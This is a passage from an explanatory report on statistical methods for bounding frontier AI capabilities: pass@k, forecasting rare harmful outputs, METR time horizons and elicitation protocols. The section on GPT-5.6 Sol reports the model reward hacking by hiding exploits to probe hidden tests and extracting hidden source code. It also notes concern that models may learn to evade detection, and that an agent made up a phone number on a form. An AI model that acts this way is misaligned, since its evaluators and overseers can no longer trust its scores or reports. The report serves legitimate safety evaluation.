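1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the formula gives the share of all possible groups of k recorded attempts that contain a success. With one success in 10 attempts, half of the possible groups of five include it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. Using the observed success rate of 10% to compute 1 − 0.9⁵ gives 41%. Simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) show that this simpler method underestimates pass@k on average, which is the dangerous direction of error when setting an upper limit.

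When k is larger than the number of attempts made, evaluators have to extrapolate, and they need more than the average success rate to do so. A model with a 10% chance of success at every task completes over 99% of them within 50 attempts at each. A model with a 20% chance at half the tasks and no chance at the rest also averages 10%, but it never completes more than half the tasks.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, therefore estimate how success rates vary across tasks. They assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. They choose the α and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely, then average 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over the fitted curve. The average works out as

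pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. With invented values of α = 0.2 and β = 1.8, the mean success rate is 10%. The predicted pass@100 is about 57% and the predicted pass@1,000 about 73%, because many tasks have success rates very close to zero. If every task had a 10% chance, pass@100 would already be above 99.9%.

An older method fits a straight line to the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of k. Kazdan and colleagues object that the points are not independent, because they all come from the same attempts, and that some are much noisier than others. They add that the straight-line pattern may appear only at values of k beyond the evaluator's budget. They compared this method, an earlier one based on the beta distribution, and their own on mathematics problems, programming contests and harmful requests, using data with 10,000 recorded attempts at each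 problem. They used roughly one to 100 attempts per problem to predict the results of 10 to 1,000 attempts. Their own method's predictions were closest to the recorded results. The straight line often predicted success rates above 100%, and the beta-distribution method's predictions were consistently too low at large k.

They also allocate the budget unevenly, always making the next attempt at the problem with the fewest successes so far. Success at large k depends almost entirely on the hardest problems, so further attempts at easy ones add little information. In simulations, this helped most when there were a few very hard problems and many easy ones, but its effect was hard to isolate on the real data.

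The method doesn't help when the model has failed every attempt at every task, which is when a safety evaluator would most want help. The most likely fit then puts all the success rates at zero, so the prediction for any number of attempts is also zero, and the evaluator has only the 3/n limit. The method also assumes that attempts are independent and have a fixed chance of success, which excludes attackers who learn from each failure and change their approach. The recorded data could not measure success rates much below one in 10,000. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that large AI companies need predictions for numbers of attempts several orders of magnitude larger than those in the paper.

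### Forecasting the worst query

After release, a model may answer billions of different queries, far more than any test can include. OpenAI estimates how often its models misbehave by running them on prompts like those of real users, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that these estimates lose resolution when the behaviour is rare enough. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict such behaviour from the test queries that came closest to producing it.

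1. Estimate each test query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour, such as giving instructions for a chemical weapon. A query that has never worked may still have a p of one in a million.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. While p lies between 0 and 1, ψ can take any value, and a higher score means more risk.
3. Rank the scores. Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n reaches or exceeds. With 1,000 test queries, the highest score is roughly Q(1,000), the next is roughly Q(500), and so on.
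4. Fit the straight line log(1/n) = aψ + b to the ten highest scores.
5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release. Since log(1/n) equals −log n, the line gives −log n = aQ(n) + b, and therefore Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a. The forecast probability is exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies extremes such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of values above a threshold falls in a straight line as the threshold rises. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel type partly by analogy with how models improve during training, so the case for the straight line rests mostly on how well it fits the data.

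To illustrate the extrapolation, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a p of one in a million, so −log p is 13.8, and the worst of 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000, so −log p is 9.2. If ψ follows a straight line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by the same factor, here 9.2/13.8, or two thirds. At 10,000 queries −log p is about 6.1, and at 100,000 it is about 4.1, so p is about 1.7%. The formula gives the same answer, with a ≈ −5.68, b ≈ −19.5 and Q(100,000) ≈ −1.41. The evaluators have seen no query that works more than one time in 10,000, yet they forecast that the worst of 100,000 will work about one time in 60. Someone who found that query and sent it 100 times would have roughly an 80% chance of at least one success.

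Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, using requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents. An AI model without safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each chemical and agent. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they usually defined p as the probability of one fixed sentence containing the dangerous fact, which they could calculate from the model's log-probabilities.

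The forecasts of the worst query's probability were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. The new method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, and the baseline did so in 72%. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error for the worst of 10,000 queries from 2.15 orders of magnitude to 1.29.

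Errors were much smaller in two other experiments. In one, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term, which is closer to what an attacker would care about. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would work more than half the time. In the other, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different system prompts (the standing instructions a business gives a model) and forecast how likely it was to choose power-seeking or similar answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.06. The probabilities were probably higher in these two experiments, which leaves less room for errors of several orders of magnitude.

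A forecast that is too low a third of the time is far from a 95% upper limit, and the paper leaves uncertainty ranges to later work. It also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, which fails when attackers adapt their queries to the model or ordinary users find new uses for it. The method is also better suited to testing refusals than skills, because nearly all of the paper's test queries ask for facts that the model may already know, and log-probabilities are of little use on long agent tasks.

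### Later tests of the forecasts

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat collection. They measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the worst result among 2,050 other prompts.

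They trace the error to three sources. Random noise in the highest test scores tends to make forecasts too high when evaluators fit a line to ten points, which may explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. If the true tail curves away from a straight line, forecasts can be too high or too low. If a rare kind of query is missing from the test set, forecasts are too low. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A deployment set of 891 prompts usually contained at least one, but a test set of 44 usually contained none, and a line fitted only to ordinary prompts could not have predicted how well those attacks worked.

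Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until its worst cases follow the line. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A developer could do this before release, but outside evaluators with a few days could not. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters.

Other work has improved the measurement of p itself. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 10,000 random samples per request produced at least one harmful answer for 74.0% of them. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%.

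Taking 10,000 samples of every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the alteration makes harmful answers a thousand times more likely, raising their rate from one in 10,000 to 10%. Among 500 samples, about 50 are harmful, each counts as 0.001, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, evaluators would most likely see no harmful answers, and the zero-success limit would be 0.6%, sixty times the true rate.

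In their tests, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But it needs access to the model's weights and an AI judge to decide which answers are harmful. It can also miss a kind of harmful answer that the altered model rarely gives.

Their results also show how little one wording of a request can establish. They had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective, and the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the chance went from about one in eight million to 28%. Estimates from a random 30% of the rewritten requests did predict the worst cases among the other 70%, but both parts came from the same collection, and the second was little more than twice the size of the first.

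Together, the tests support using these forecasts as a warning. A high forecast gives a developer good reason to act before release, but a low forecast is much weaker evidence of safety, because the known failures on real prompts were all underestimates.

### Estimating what has not appeared yet

Some capabilities are better counted than scored, such as the different kinds of software flaw a model can find. Evaluators who have seen 60 kinds would like to know how many more they would see if they continued. Ecologists have the same problem with species they have not yet caught, and they often use the Good–Turing estimate. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind as the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations.

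The last observation is new only if its kind appears nowhere else in the list. Any of the observations could have come last, so the share whose kind appears only once is a fair estimate of how often a new kind turns up.

Suppose a model finds 200 flaws of 60 kinds, and 30 of those kinds appear only once. The chance that the next flaw it finds is of a new kind is about 30/200, or 15%. Evaluators can't work out from this how many kinds are missing, because a few dozen moderately rare kinds or thousands of very rare ones could make up the 15%.

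Statisticians estimate the number of new kinds from how many kinds were seen once (n₁), twice (n₂), three times (n₃) and so on. A further t times as much testing as has already been done should reveal about tn₁ − t²n₂ + t³n₃ − … new kinds. This formula works when t is 1 or less. For t = 10, with n₁ = 30, n₂ = 10 and n₃ = 5, the first three terms are 300, −1,000 and 5,000, and the sum is useless. Smoothed versions of the formula shrink the later terms to keep the estimate stable.

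Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied a smoothed version to language models' knowledge. They repeatedly asked nine models to list mathematical theorems or human diseases, checked the answers against reference sources and counted how often each item appeared. GPT-3.5 named 868 theorems and GPT-4o named 702. But more of GPT-4o's theorems appeared only rarely in its answers, so its estimated total was higher, at 1,189 against 1,064 for GPT-3.5. LLaMA-V3-70B named 1,777 diseases, and its estimated total was 7,564.

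The researchers checked the method by hiding part of their data and predicting the rest. The predictions were close, but the hidden part was at most three times as large as the visible part. The published totals assume 100 times as much further questioning, and some of them are inconsistent. For DeepSeek-V3, the estimates were 241 theorems but only 203 mathematical concepts of all kinds, including theorems. Clearer instructions and requests for longer lists also raised the estimated totals, so the totals depend on how the model is prompted as well as on the model itself.

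Li and colleagues add that knowing a theorem's name is different from understanding it, and a similar caution applies to dangerous skills. Counting kinds of flaw requires a reliable way to check each one and to decide when two are the same. Even then, the coverage gap remains, because more runs cannot add a kind of flaw to the count if none of the test programs contains it.

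## When the test tasks are too few, too easy or open to cheating

METR's time horizon is probably the most widely quoted measure of what AI agents can do. In 2026, the best models began to complete most of its tasks, including some of the hardest, which left a serious gap in its coverage.

### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure so that a score would mean something in human terms. The current procedure, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, works like this:

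1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.
2. The AI agent attempts each task six times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. Reviewers then look for reward hacking and rescore attempts where necessary.
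3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time t. One way to write it is σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where β is how fast success falls away each time the task length doubles.
4. The 50% time horizon is h, the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.
5. For the confidence interval, METR redraws families of similar tasks, tasks and runs at random from its data, fits a new curve to each redrawn set, and sees how widely the results vary.

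A model with a two-hour horizon may still succeed at some longer tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Why the upper limit runs away

Suppose a small suite has 20 tasks that take people 2 hours and 5 that take them 16 hours. A model completes 18 of the short tasks (90%) and 2 of the long ones (40%). With only two task lengths, the fitted curve passes exactly through both success rates, so the horizon is easy to work out by hand.

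The logistic curve becomes a straight line when success rates are written as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The log-odds are 2.20 at 2 hours and −0.41 at 16 hours. Sixteen hours is three doublings of two hours, so the line falls by about 0.87 per doubling. It reaches zero, which corresponds to a 50% success rate, after 2.20/0.87 = 2.53 doublings, at 11.6 hours. The 80% horizon is 3.8 hours.

To get an interval, the evaluators draw five long tasks at random from the original five, putting each one back after drawing it, so a resample may include one task twice and leave out another. In the table, the short tasks stay at 90% to keep the arithmetic simple.

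| Successes among the five long tasks drawn | Share of resamples | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | Just over 2 hours |
| 1 | 26% | 7.2 hours |
| 2 | 35% | 11.6 hours |
| 3 | 23% | 26 hours |
| 4 | 8% | 560 hours |
| 5 | 1% | None, because the curve never falls to 50% |

Dropping the highest and lowest 2.5% leaves an interval from just over 2 hours to 560 hours. The longest task in the suite is only 16 hours, so the upper bound comes from extending a nearly flat line for another five doublings. A single extra success is enough to move the horizon from 26 hours to 560. With 50 long tasks and the same 40% success rate, the interval would be about 8 to 19 hours.

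In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. After the change, the upper limit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

The new interval still leaves out some of the uncertainty. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26, and resampling tasks and runs does not show how far off those estimates may be. The choice of tasks also affects the measured horizon. With the new suite, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell 57%. METR attributes these changes mainly to the different tasks and to random noise, and most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals.

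### Claude Mythos Preview reaches the top of the suite

METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and reported a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. On 8 May, it added the model to its public chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite.

The "at least" in the estimate for Mythos Preview sets no upper limit, since horizons of 20 and 50 hours would both satisfy it. The true horizon could also be below the stated minimum, because sampling error can make an estimate too high. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for the slightly weaker Claude Opus 4.6, which was estimated at 12 hours. METR's David Rein wrote of that result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The Mythos Preview estimate also applies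 only to tasks like METR's, with METR's scaffold and budget.

Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the suite still has plenty of headroom at 80% or 95% success. He is right that an 80% horizon can be measurable when the 50% horizon is not. In the invented data, completing a third long task moves the 80% horizon only from 3.8 to 5.1 hours. But an 80% horizon shows how reliable the model is, and someone who can keep trying may need only an occasional success. The same invented model's 10% horizon is about 67 hours, more than four times the length of the longest task in the suite. So the headroom Marcus points to is of little use to evaluators who need to rule out a capability.

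Another suite, which tests what models can do without writing out a chain of thought, has reached a similar limit. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* could place that model's 50% horizon only between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely between 15 and 40 minutes. The suite's developers had earlier predicted a horizon of about 30 minutes at the end of the decade.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and three ways to count cheating

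In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its public release. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version, which the name suggests had fewer safeguards. METR could also read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI supplied a setup guide for its Codex scaffold and updated its answers to the main questions from METR's assessment of four companies earlier that year.

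METR started running GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon suite and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. It counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. On one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR cautions that the scaffold's prompts and the tasks' wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

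METR normally scores cheating as failure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it also calculated the results with cheating counted as success and with those attempts excluded. The last column of the table shows the same calculations for the small invented suite, assuming the model cheated on two of the three long tasks it had not completed honestly.

| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol, 50% horizon | 95% interval | Invented suite, 50% horizon |
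|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 11.6 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 42 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None stated | 560 hours |

Each row rests on a different assumption about what the model would have done without cheating. Scoring an exploit as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which nobody tested, while scoring it as a success assumes that it could have. Discarding the attempt assumes that the model cheats equally often on tasks it can and cannot do. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, the discarded attempts are mostly failures and the estimated horizon is too long.

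METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest lies far beyond the range in which METR trusts the suite. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The lowest figure lies within the suite's range, but it depends on METR having caught the cheating and on the rule for scoring it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview. A reader who saw only that figure could easily have concluded that OpenAI's new model was unremarkable.

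To put an upper bound on GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities, METR considered scores OpenAI had shared from other benchmarks, as well as the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. It therefore did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research, or that it met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

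This argument bounds GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities by comparing it with other leading models, but METR could not say exactly how capable the best of those were either. Relying on the trend can also mislead, because evaluators could miss a model that breaks it, which is the kind they most need to catch. A loose bound could still support the conclusion because full automation of AI research was a distant enough threshold. The same evidence would give much weaker support to a claim that the model could not do a 40-hour task.

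Because the cheating was so overt, and because OpenAI had detected and shared similar incidents, METR thought OpenAI would probably notice more serious misalignment too. METR added that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. If a future model cheats as often but hides it better, reviewers will also score its exploits as honest successes, and its time horizon will rise without anyone knowing why.

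METR has other ways to check a task suite, such as the search for broken tasks and the composite-agent ceiling it used in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It can also replace scores that are easy to game or max out.

### Measuring without a top mark

METR (July 2026) proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than an AI agent at improving something. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants get credit for each percentage point of added speed, so an agent can't reach a maximum score by passing every task.

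METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each past improvement. Both methods suggested that each 1% of extra speed took about 16 hours of human work, or very roughly $2,500. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each and started them from a highly optimised record. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise.

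The measure removes one ceiling, but it covers a single problem on which people had already made 82 improvements. A poor result may mean that few improvements remain, and a good one is weak evidence of a model's ability to do research with a less obvious goal.

METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September 2026. METR asked whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the model was in development. It had API access for 10 business days and tested the model on just five tasks. One was a constrained version of the speedrun, and another used a set of rated arguments to test conceptual reasoning.

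These questions are a sensible way around the ceiling, because the developer needs to know only whether the model is past a certain point, not its precise time horizon. But five tasks provide limited coverage, and METR called the evaluation preliminary and did not try to verify whether the model crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

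Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model judges its AI research capabilities to be at or slightly above those of Claude Mythos 5.1, and "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". Anthropic's internal measures did not show that AI had produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and the company described external testing as consistent with its judgement. Part of the bound is a comparison with an earlier model, as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

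METR later studied Anthropic's internal data in more depth. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration, though not necessarily all of it, to AI. The two findings can therefore both be true, but together they put the acceleration close to the level that September's reassurance was meant to rule out. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic already appeared to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Anthropic redacted some key findings, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

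Claude Opus 5.5 was still the latest model in METR's list of evaluation reports in late November. On 20 November, METR published a broader update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

### What a suite leaves out

Even a suite with hundreds of very long tasks would cover only some kinds of work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on Kwa and colleagues' own list of differences between their tasks and real ones. A program must be able to score every task, which rules out work that calls for difficult judgements of value. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with other agents. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource or severely penalize a mistake.

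Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace workers or cause a catastrophe. That seems too strong, but there is good evidence that models do worse on messier work. METR itself found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real research. He adds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than projected from METR's chart.

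When setting an upper limit, it is safer to overestimate a model's capabilities than to underestimate them. If real intrusions are messier than the test tasks, a model that fails the test tasks will probably fail at real intrusions too. It is more dangerous for the tests to leave out whole subjects. METR's suite consists mostly of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A low horizon on this suite therefore puts no limit on what a model can do in biology or persuasion.

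### A few long tasks in the real world

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues proposed a different kind of test in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (May 2026). Evaluators give an agent one or a few tasks that would take people days or weeks, usually in a real setting with live services. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the skill being tested. The evaluators then read the agent's logs closely rather than reduce its work to a single score.

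Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate ability. They can overstate it because a task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train on, and because test questions leak into training data. They can understate it because an agent that could do the work may get stuck on a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots), a rate limit or a badly designed button. Benchmarks also tend to have small budgets per task, since evaluators must run hundreds of tasks to get a reliable average. The researchers want to know the most an agent can do with enough money and help, and they think such results can warn policymakers of abilities that will soon be common.

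In the first trial, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They told the agent that it was being evaluated and could ask for help with things like CAPTCHAs, because otherwise it might have avoided asking. In about 45 minutes, it wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it 10 days later.

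People intervened five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules, the researchers' own approval step or a software crash, and the fifth came when the agent lost track of credentials it already had. A pass-or-fail benchmark could have counted any of these as a failure. The logs also showed problems that a pass mark would have hidden. The agent invented a phone number for Apple's review form, and the finished app has a sound switch that does nothing. Writing and submitting the app cost $25, while checking on Apple's decision cost about $975.

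Human help makes the test more realistic for some threats than for others. A criminal using an AI agent can solve a CAPTCHA for it, so a test in which the evaluator does the same is relevant to that threat. An agent acting without human knowledge would have to get past the CAPTCHA by itself, so help could make it seem more capable than it is. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that intervention makes it harder to separate what the agent did from what people did, and they ask evaluators to record every intervention.

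Publishing an app once does not show how often the agent would succeed, which might be nine times out of ten or one time in fifty. Kapoor and colleagues accept this, and note that results can vary more between runs of the same agent than between agents. They recommend reporting success per dollar or over many attempts where evaluators can afford it. The 299 straight failures needed to conclude that a success rate is below 1% would cost about $300,000 at the price of the app experiment, and about $6 million at the $20,000 that Anthropic spent having Claude agents build a C compiler.

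Kapoor and colleagues call their aim "upper-bound" elicitation because they look for an agent's best performance, but a success in such a test establishes only a lower bound. If the agent had failed, the formula for zero successes would have allowed a success rate as high as 95%. Open-world evaluations are therefore better at overturning an inability argument than at supporting one. Their results are also robust to evaluation awareness only when the agent succeeds. As Kapoor and colleagues say, success demonstrates the capability whether or not the agent knew about the test, but an agent that knows about the test can choose to fail it.

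## How much more a model can do with better prompting, tools and training

The same model can score very differently on the same tasks depending on how evaluators set it up. In one extreme example, Project Naptime's scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on one class of memory errors from 5% to 71%. To account for such gains, evaluators need to know which methods exist, who could use them and how much they tend to raise scores.

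### The methods and who can use them

Prompting takes the fewest resources. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives the example of prompts that encourage a model to think strategically or break a task into parts. Evaluators can also give the model tools, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access. A scaffold can have the model revise its own work in a loop, or have several copies criticise each other's answers.

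More computation per attempt lets a model reason for longer, take more steps and recover from mistakes. Evaluators usually measure this computation in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The record of a long attempt eventually exceeds the amount of text the model can take in at once, so many scaffolds replace the older part with a summary. This is called compaction.

Choosing the best of several attempts requires some way to tell which one is best. If a model has a 30% chance of answering correctly, eight attempts include at least one correct answer 94% of the time, but someone who picks one of the eight at random is right only 30% of the time. Hackers have little trouble choosing because an attack visibly works or fails, while someone following laboratory advice may not find out for weeks whether it worked. A majority vote among the answers needs no outside check,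 but it helps only if the correct answer is the most common one.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training strengthens the behavior that led to success.

| Method | User of the company's service | Thief of the weights | Later developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools and scaffolds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
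| More computation per attempt | Up to the company's limits | As far as their hardware allows | Yes |
| Best of several attempts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Only if the company offers it | Yes, with enough data and skill | Yes, often with the original training tools and data |

The later developer may be the company itself, since it will probably keep improving the model and its scaffold after the evaluation. A company that guards its weights well can worry less about theft, but it still has to allow for its own future work. If it publishes the weights, anyone can do at least as much with the model as a thief could. AISI cites research estimating that the gains from elicitation are comparable to those from using five to twenty times as much computation in training.

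### METR's protocol for handling failures

METR published an elicitation protocol in 2024. Its aim was to estimate what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work, without making evaluators do all of that work first. It has five main steps:

1. Divide the tasks into a development set and a test set. Evaluators who keep adjusting a prompt to the same tasks end up fitting the quirks of those tasks, so they need fresh ones for the final score.
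2. Do the basic elicitation. The model should have training in following instructions and using tools, and the best scaffold available.
3. Run the model on the development tasks and sort its failures by how easy they would be to fix.
4. Fix every easy failure and work on the harder ones. Stop after dealing with all the major types, or after fixing the five most important causes if new ones keep appearing.
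5. Run the model on the test tasks. Fix any easy failures that remain, or count those attempts as successes, and let the other failures stand.

METR calls failures that are easy to fix "spurious". They include refusals, a bug that cuts off the instructions, and an agent that submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget unspent. An attentive person without expertise in the subject should be able to spot such a failure, and one fix should work across nearly all tasks. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. METR also recognises tradeoff failures, where a fix that helps on one task may hurt performance on another. For example, an agent may check its work so carefully that it runs out of budget. Evaluators can treat tradeoff failures as spurious, or try to fix them on the development tasks and then accept the failures that remain.

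In the invented case from the start of the report, the model failed 40 of 50 tasks. Suppose it refused six of them and a bug cut off the instructions for another four. Counting these ten as successes raises the score from 20% to 40%. The model might have failed some of them anyway, but overestimating its capability is safer than underestimating it.

METR also describes warning signs, such as scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on repeated runs of one task, which suggest an ambiguous instruction, a crash or a lucky guess. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests overfitting. At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. METR suggests checking this claim by asking another team to try.

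That last check matters because evaluators may mistake a failure for a real one when they don't know how to fix it. Before Project Naptime, many of GPT-4 Turbo's failures on memory errors could have been mistaken for real ones. When METR published the protocol, it had not yet used it in a full evaluation, and it described its recommendations as informed guesses.

### What post-training added to GPT-4

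In a companion study, METR measured how much OpenAI's post-training (the training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant) had improved GPT-4 as an agent. METR used 195 fairly easy tasks, such as building a simple web service, repairing a server and answering research questions, with a limit of 500,000 tokens per task.

With the same simple scaffold, the raw model completed 5% of the tasks (±2 percentage points) and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30% (±6 points). METR put the gain at 26 points, about as much as it got by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold.

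METR then tried to improve on this with better prompts and more tools. It also had the model propose eight actions at every step and used a second model, which it had trained on 8,947 human ratings, to pick the best. Together these changes raised the score to 38%, a gain of 8 points that was not statistically significant. Two popular open-source scaffolds did worse than METR's simplest one.

METR tentatively concluded that evaluators must test a model with competent fine-tuning, and that once they have done so, dramatic further gains are hard to find. But it had spent only a day or two prompting the raw model, which may exaggerate OpenAI's contribution. It could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service, which may understate what someone with the weights could add. It still expected substantial room for improvement.

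METR's results are now mainly of historical interest. Its agents stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, whereas recent models make use of budgets a hundred times larger.

### Treating elicitation as an experiment

AISI's protocol, published in July 2025, is a checklist for researchers testing whether a particular technique works. They choose a suitable baseline, because without one a team that tries a new scaffold on a new model cannot tell which of the two raised the score. They also decide what type of analysis to do, run a pilot, and check that differences between the test and development tasks do not distort the result and that no solutions have leaked into the prompts or training data.

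Researchers report failed techniques as well as successful ones, so that colleagues don't repeat the work. A record of failures is also better evidence for an upper limit on capability than a list of successes, because it shows how hard people looked for improvements. The checklist also covers how to elicit capabilities, including fixing glaring failures and trying every prompting technique that might help. AISI describes some of this advice as evolving norms.

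AISI also matches elicitation to particular attackers, who differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. Evaluating what a lone amateur could do may need only simple prompts and common tools, while evaluating what a state could do would need extensive fine-tuning.

Published research seldom describes elicitation in this much detail. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and programming. Among papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts stated whether the mode was on. Only 5.6% of full texts on models that can use tools stated whether the models had access to them. Just 1.18% reported every applicable setting, rising to 3.0% for papers published in 2026.

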